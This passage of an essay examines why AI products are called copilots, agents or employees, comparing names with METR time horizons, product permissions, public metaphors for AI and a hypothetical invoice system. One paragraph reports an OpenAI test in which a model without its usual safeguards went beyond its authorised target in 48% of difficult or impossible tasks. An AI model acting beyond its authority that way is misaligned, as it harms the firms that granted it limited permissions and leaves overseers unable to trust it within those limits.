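The other explanation is that the name followed a different kind of capability from the one METR's tasks measure. Kasava's author blamed companies' disappointment with AI employees on missing context. METR's tasks hardly test for this because they come with everything needed to complete them. METR compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project. If AI could reliably do only about 10 or 15 minutes of real work, as Naam's figures suggest, then a metaphor that keeps a person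 involved throughout described it fairly.

The return of "exoskeleton" may be a retreat to a more modest name after systems disappointed, as the capability account predicts, but the evidence that they disappointed comes mostly from Kasava itself. The other retreats had different causes. Lattice gave up its digital workers before anyone could have been disappointed by them, and Tesla dropped "Autopilot" from its marketing in California under pressure from the state.

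### One model, several names

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it planned to offer the same model to ChatGPT's subscribers, to developers and through Amazon's cloud service. The OpenAI announcement also quotes a customer who was putting the model into Devin on launch day. The same model was therefore used in both a chatbot and a product called a "software engineer", so its abilities can't explain the difference in name.

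The products differ in what they permit the model to do. A chatbot mostly returns text to the person who asked, while Devin can change a company's code. If a product's name reflects these permissions, a buyer can learn something useful from it, even if she learns nothing about how capable the model is.

Permission also depends on the customer. Dots can buy things only through accounts the user has connected, so a user who connects none has an agent with little more power than a chatbot. Two firms can buy the same product, and one may let it send payments while the other lets it only draft them. The seller's name for the product and the model's time horizon are the same in both firms.

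Before granting a model more permission, a careful firm would consider a third quality, whether the model stays within its existing limits. OpenAI tested this by giving models difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards it has in normal use, went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI told customers they could therefore delegate "with greater confidence". The test is the company's own, and a model might behave differently elsewhere. But if the result holds up, it is a better reason than a longer horizon to call something an agent, because people expect an agent to stay within its authority.

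Microsoft's names for its AI products do not closely follow what the products can do or are allowed to do. "Copilot" implies that a human is in command, while the names of two Copilot features, Autopilot and Cowork, imply that the human may be elsewhere. Nerlich reports on Making Science Public that Ars Technica once counted about a dozen Microsoft products called Copilot.

The horizon grew from nine seconds for GPT-3 to about 40 hours for the models of late 2026, a factor of 16,000, and Copilot still had the same name. Nerlich's post suggests that Microsoft keeps the name because it is familiar, which is a simpler explanation than the cynical one, that Microsoft wants customers to stay responsible. When Microsoft renamed Bing Chat, it spoke of bringing "the same familiarity" that Copilot had achieved in its other products. A well-known brand is expensive to replace, whatever it implies about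 who is in command.

The cases suggest that capability explains the general trend in names better than it explains any particular name. Sellers talked more about delegation as AI became able to do longer tasks. But capability alone does not explain why "employee" came so early, why "copilot" has lasted so long, or why the same model has several names at once. This judgement relies on a few famous products, and companies seldom publish their reasons for choosing a name. A fairer test would include every AI product launched since 2021, even those now forgotten.

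### What the public calls AI

The public names AI too, as sellers do. For *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like…" with the best metaphor for how AI works. They recruited 12,933 people, about 1,000 a month, between May 2023 and August 2024, with four months missing for technical reasons. They removed 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's own, and kept 11,790 metaphors in total.

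Software grouped the metaphors by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups into 20. Some people compared AI to a tool or a library, others to a friend, a teacher, a brain, a god or a thief.

Cheng and colleagues measured anthropomorphism by using a language model to compare the probabilities of different pronouns for each metaphor. "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because the model gives "He is a teacher" a higher probability than "It is a teacher". By this measure, anthropomorphism rose by 34% over the period. Warmth, meaning how friendly and trustworthy the metaphors made AI sound, rose by 41%.

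Both trends seem to rest on 12 monthly averages, so they are less certain than you might expect from the number of participants. For much of this time the horizon in METR's figures hardly moved, so gains on longer tasks can't easily explain why people began to describe AI in more human terms. But chatbots started to speak aloud during these months, and many people used one for the first time. Either could make AI seem more like a person without making it better at long tasks.

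Advertising might also have had an effect. Nerlich thinks names such as "copilot" and "coworker" seem to be influencing some of the public. As evidence, she cites a 2026 article in which Cheng and others note that companies have marketed AI as assistants, agents, copilots and companions. She reports that they found rising anthropomorphism, especially among women, older people and people of colour. The 2025 paper found the same pattern, so the later article adds independent support only if it uses new data. Neither result shows that advertising caused the change. To test that, researchers would need to know which advertisements people had seen.

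The metaphors were correlated with people's attitudes to AI. Together with the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence, they accounted for about a fifth of the variation in how much people trusted it. People who called AI a thief trusted it less. But the question was about how AI works, so the answers are weak evidence of whether people see it as an assistant, a copilot or an agent in their own jobs.

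### Counting the words

A count of those words in research papers, company filings and news stories would test the competing explanations more directly. Nerlich reports that in June 2026 the first three examples Merriam-Webster gave for "copilot" all came from writing about AI, which is a small sign of what such a count might show.

Counts of how often each name is used would be easy to make but hard to interpret. "Agent" in a research paper may mean a chemical, a trader in an economic model, or a program of the kind that excited researchers in 1992. The word could become more common because more systems work alone, because more researchers study them, or because the same researchers have relabelled their work. A useful count would record what each system could do and was allowed to do, as well as its name.

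Researchers could make a cleaner comparison by collecting the names each product is given in a regulatory filing, an advertisement, a user manual and the terms of use, all from the same three months. If names follow capability, all four should change at about the same time, after the product has improved. If sellers choose names for their audience, "agent" should appear in the filing and the advertisement while the terms still describe an assistant whose work the user must check. OpenAI's terms in 2025 fit the second prediction, but one company is too few to establish a pattern.

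### If the invoice system became an agent

Suppose the developer of the invoice system updates it and changes its name from "invoice copilot" to "accounts-payable agent". The sales representative says its model can now do a week's work.

The finance manager wouldn't learn much about invoices from that. As METR explains, a thousand one-hour problems are not a 1,000-hour task, because different people could solve them at the same time. Similarly, 300 invoices that take two minutes each are a two-minute task done 300 times. A model that can spend a simulated week debugging a complicated program may still overlook a duplicate invoice.

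The manager needs to know how often the system gets a two-minute task wrong. Time horizons don't help much with this, since METR reports them for 50% and 80% success. It doesn't report a 99% horizon, because that would require many more tasks, and very short ones.

The new name also doesn't change what the system may do. If the clerk still has to approve every payment, the agent has the same authority the copilot had. Switching on automatic payments would increase the system's authority equally under either name. Before doing that, the manager could run both versions on last year's invoices and count the duplicates each one misses.
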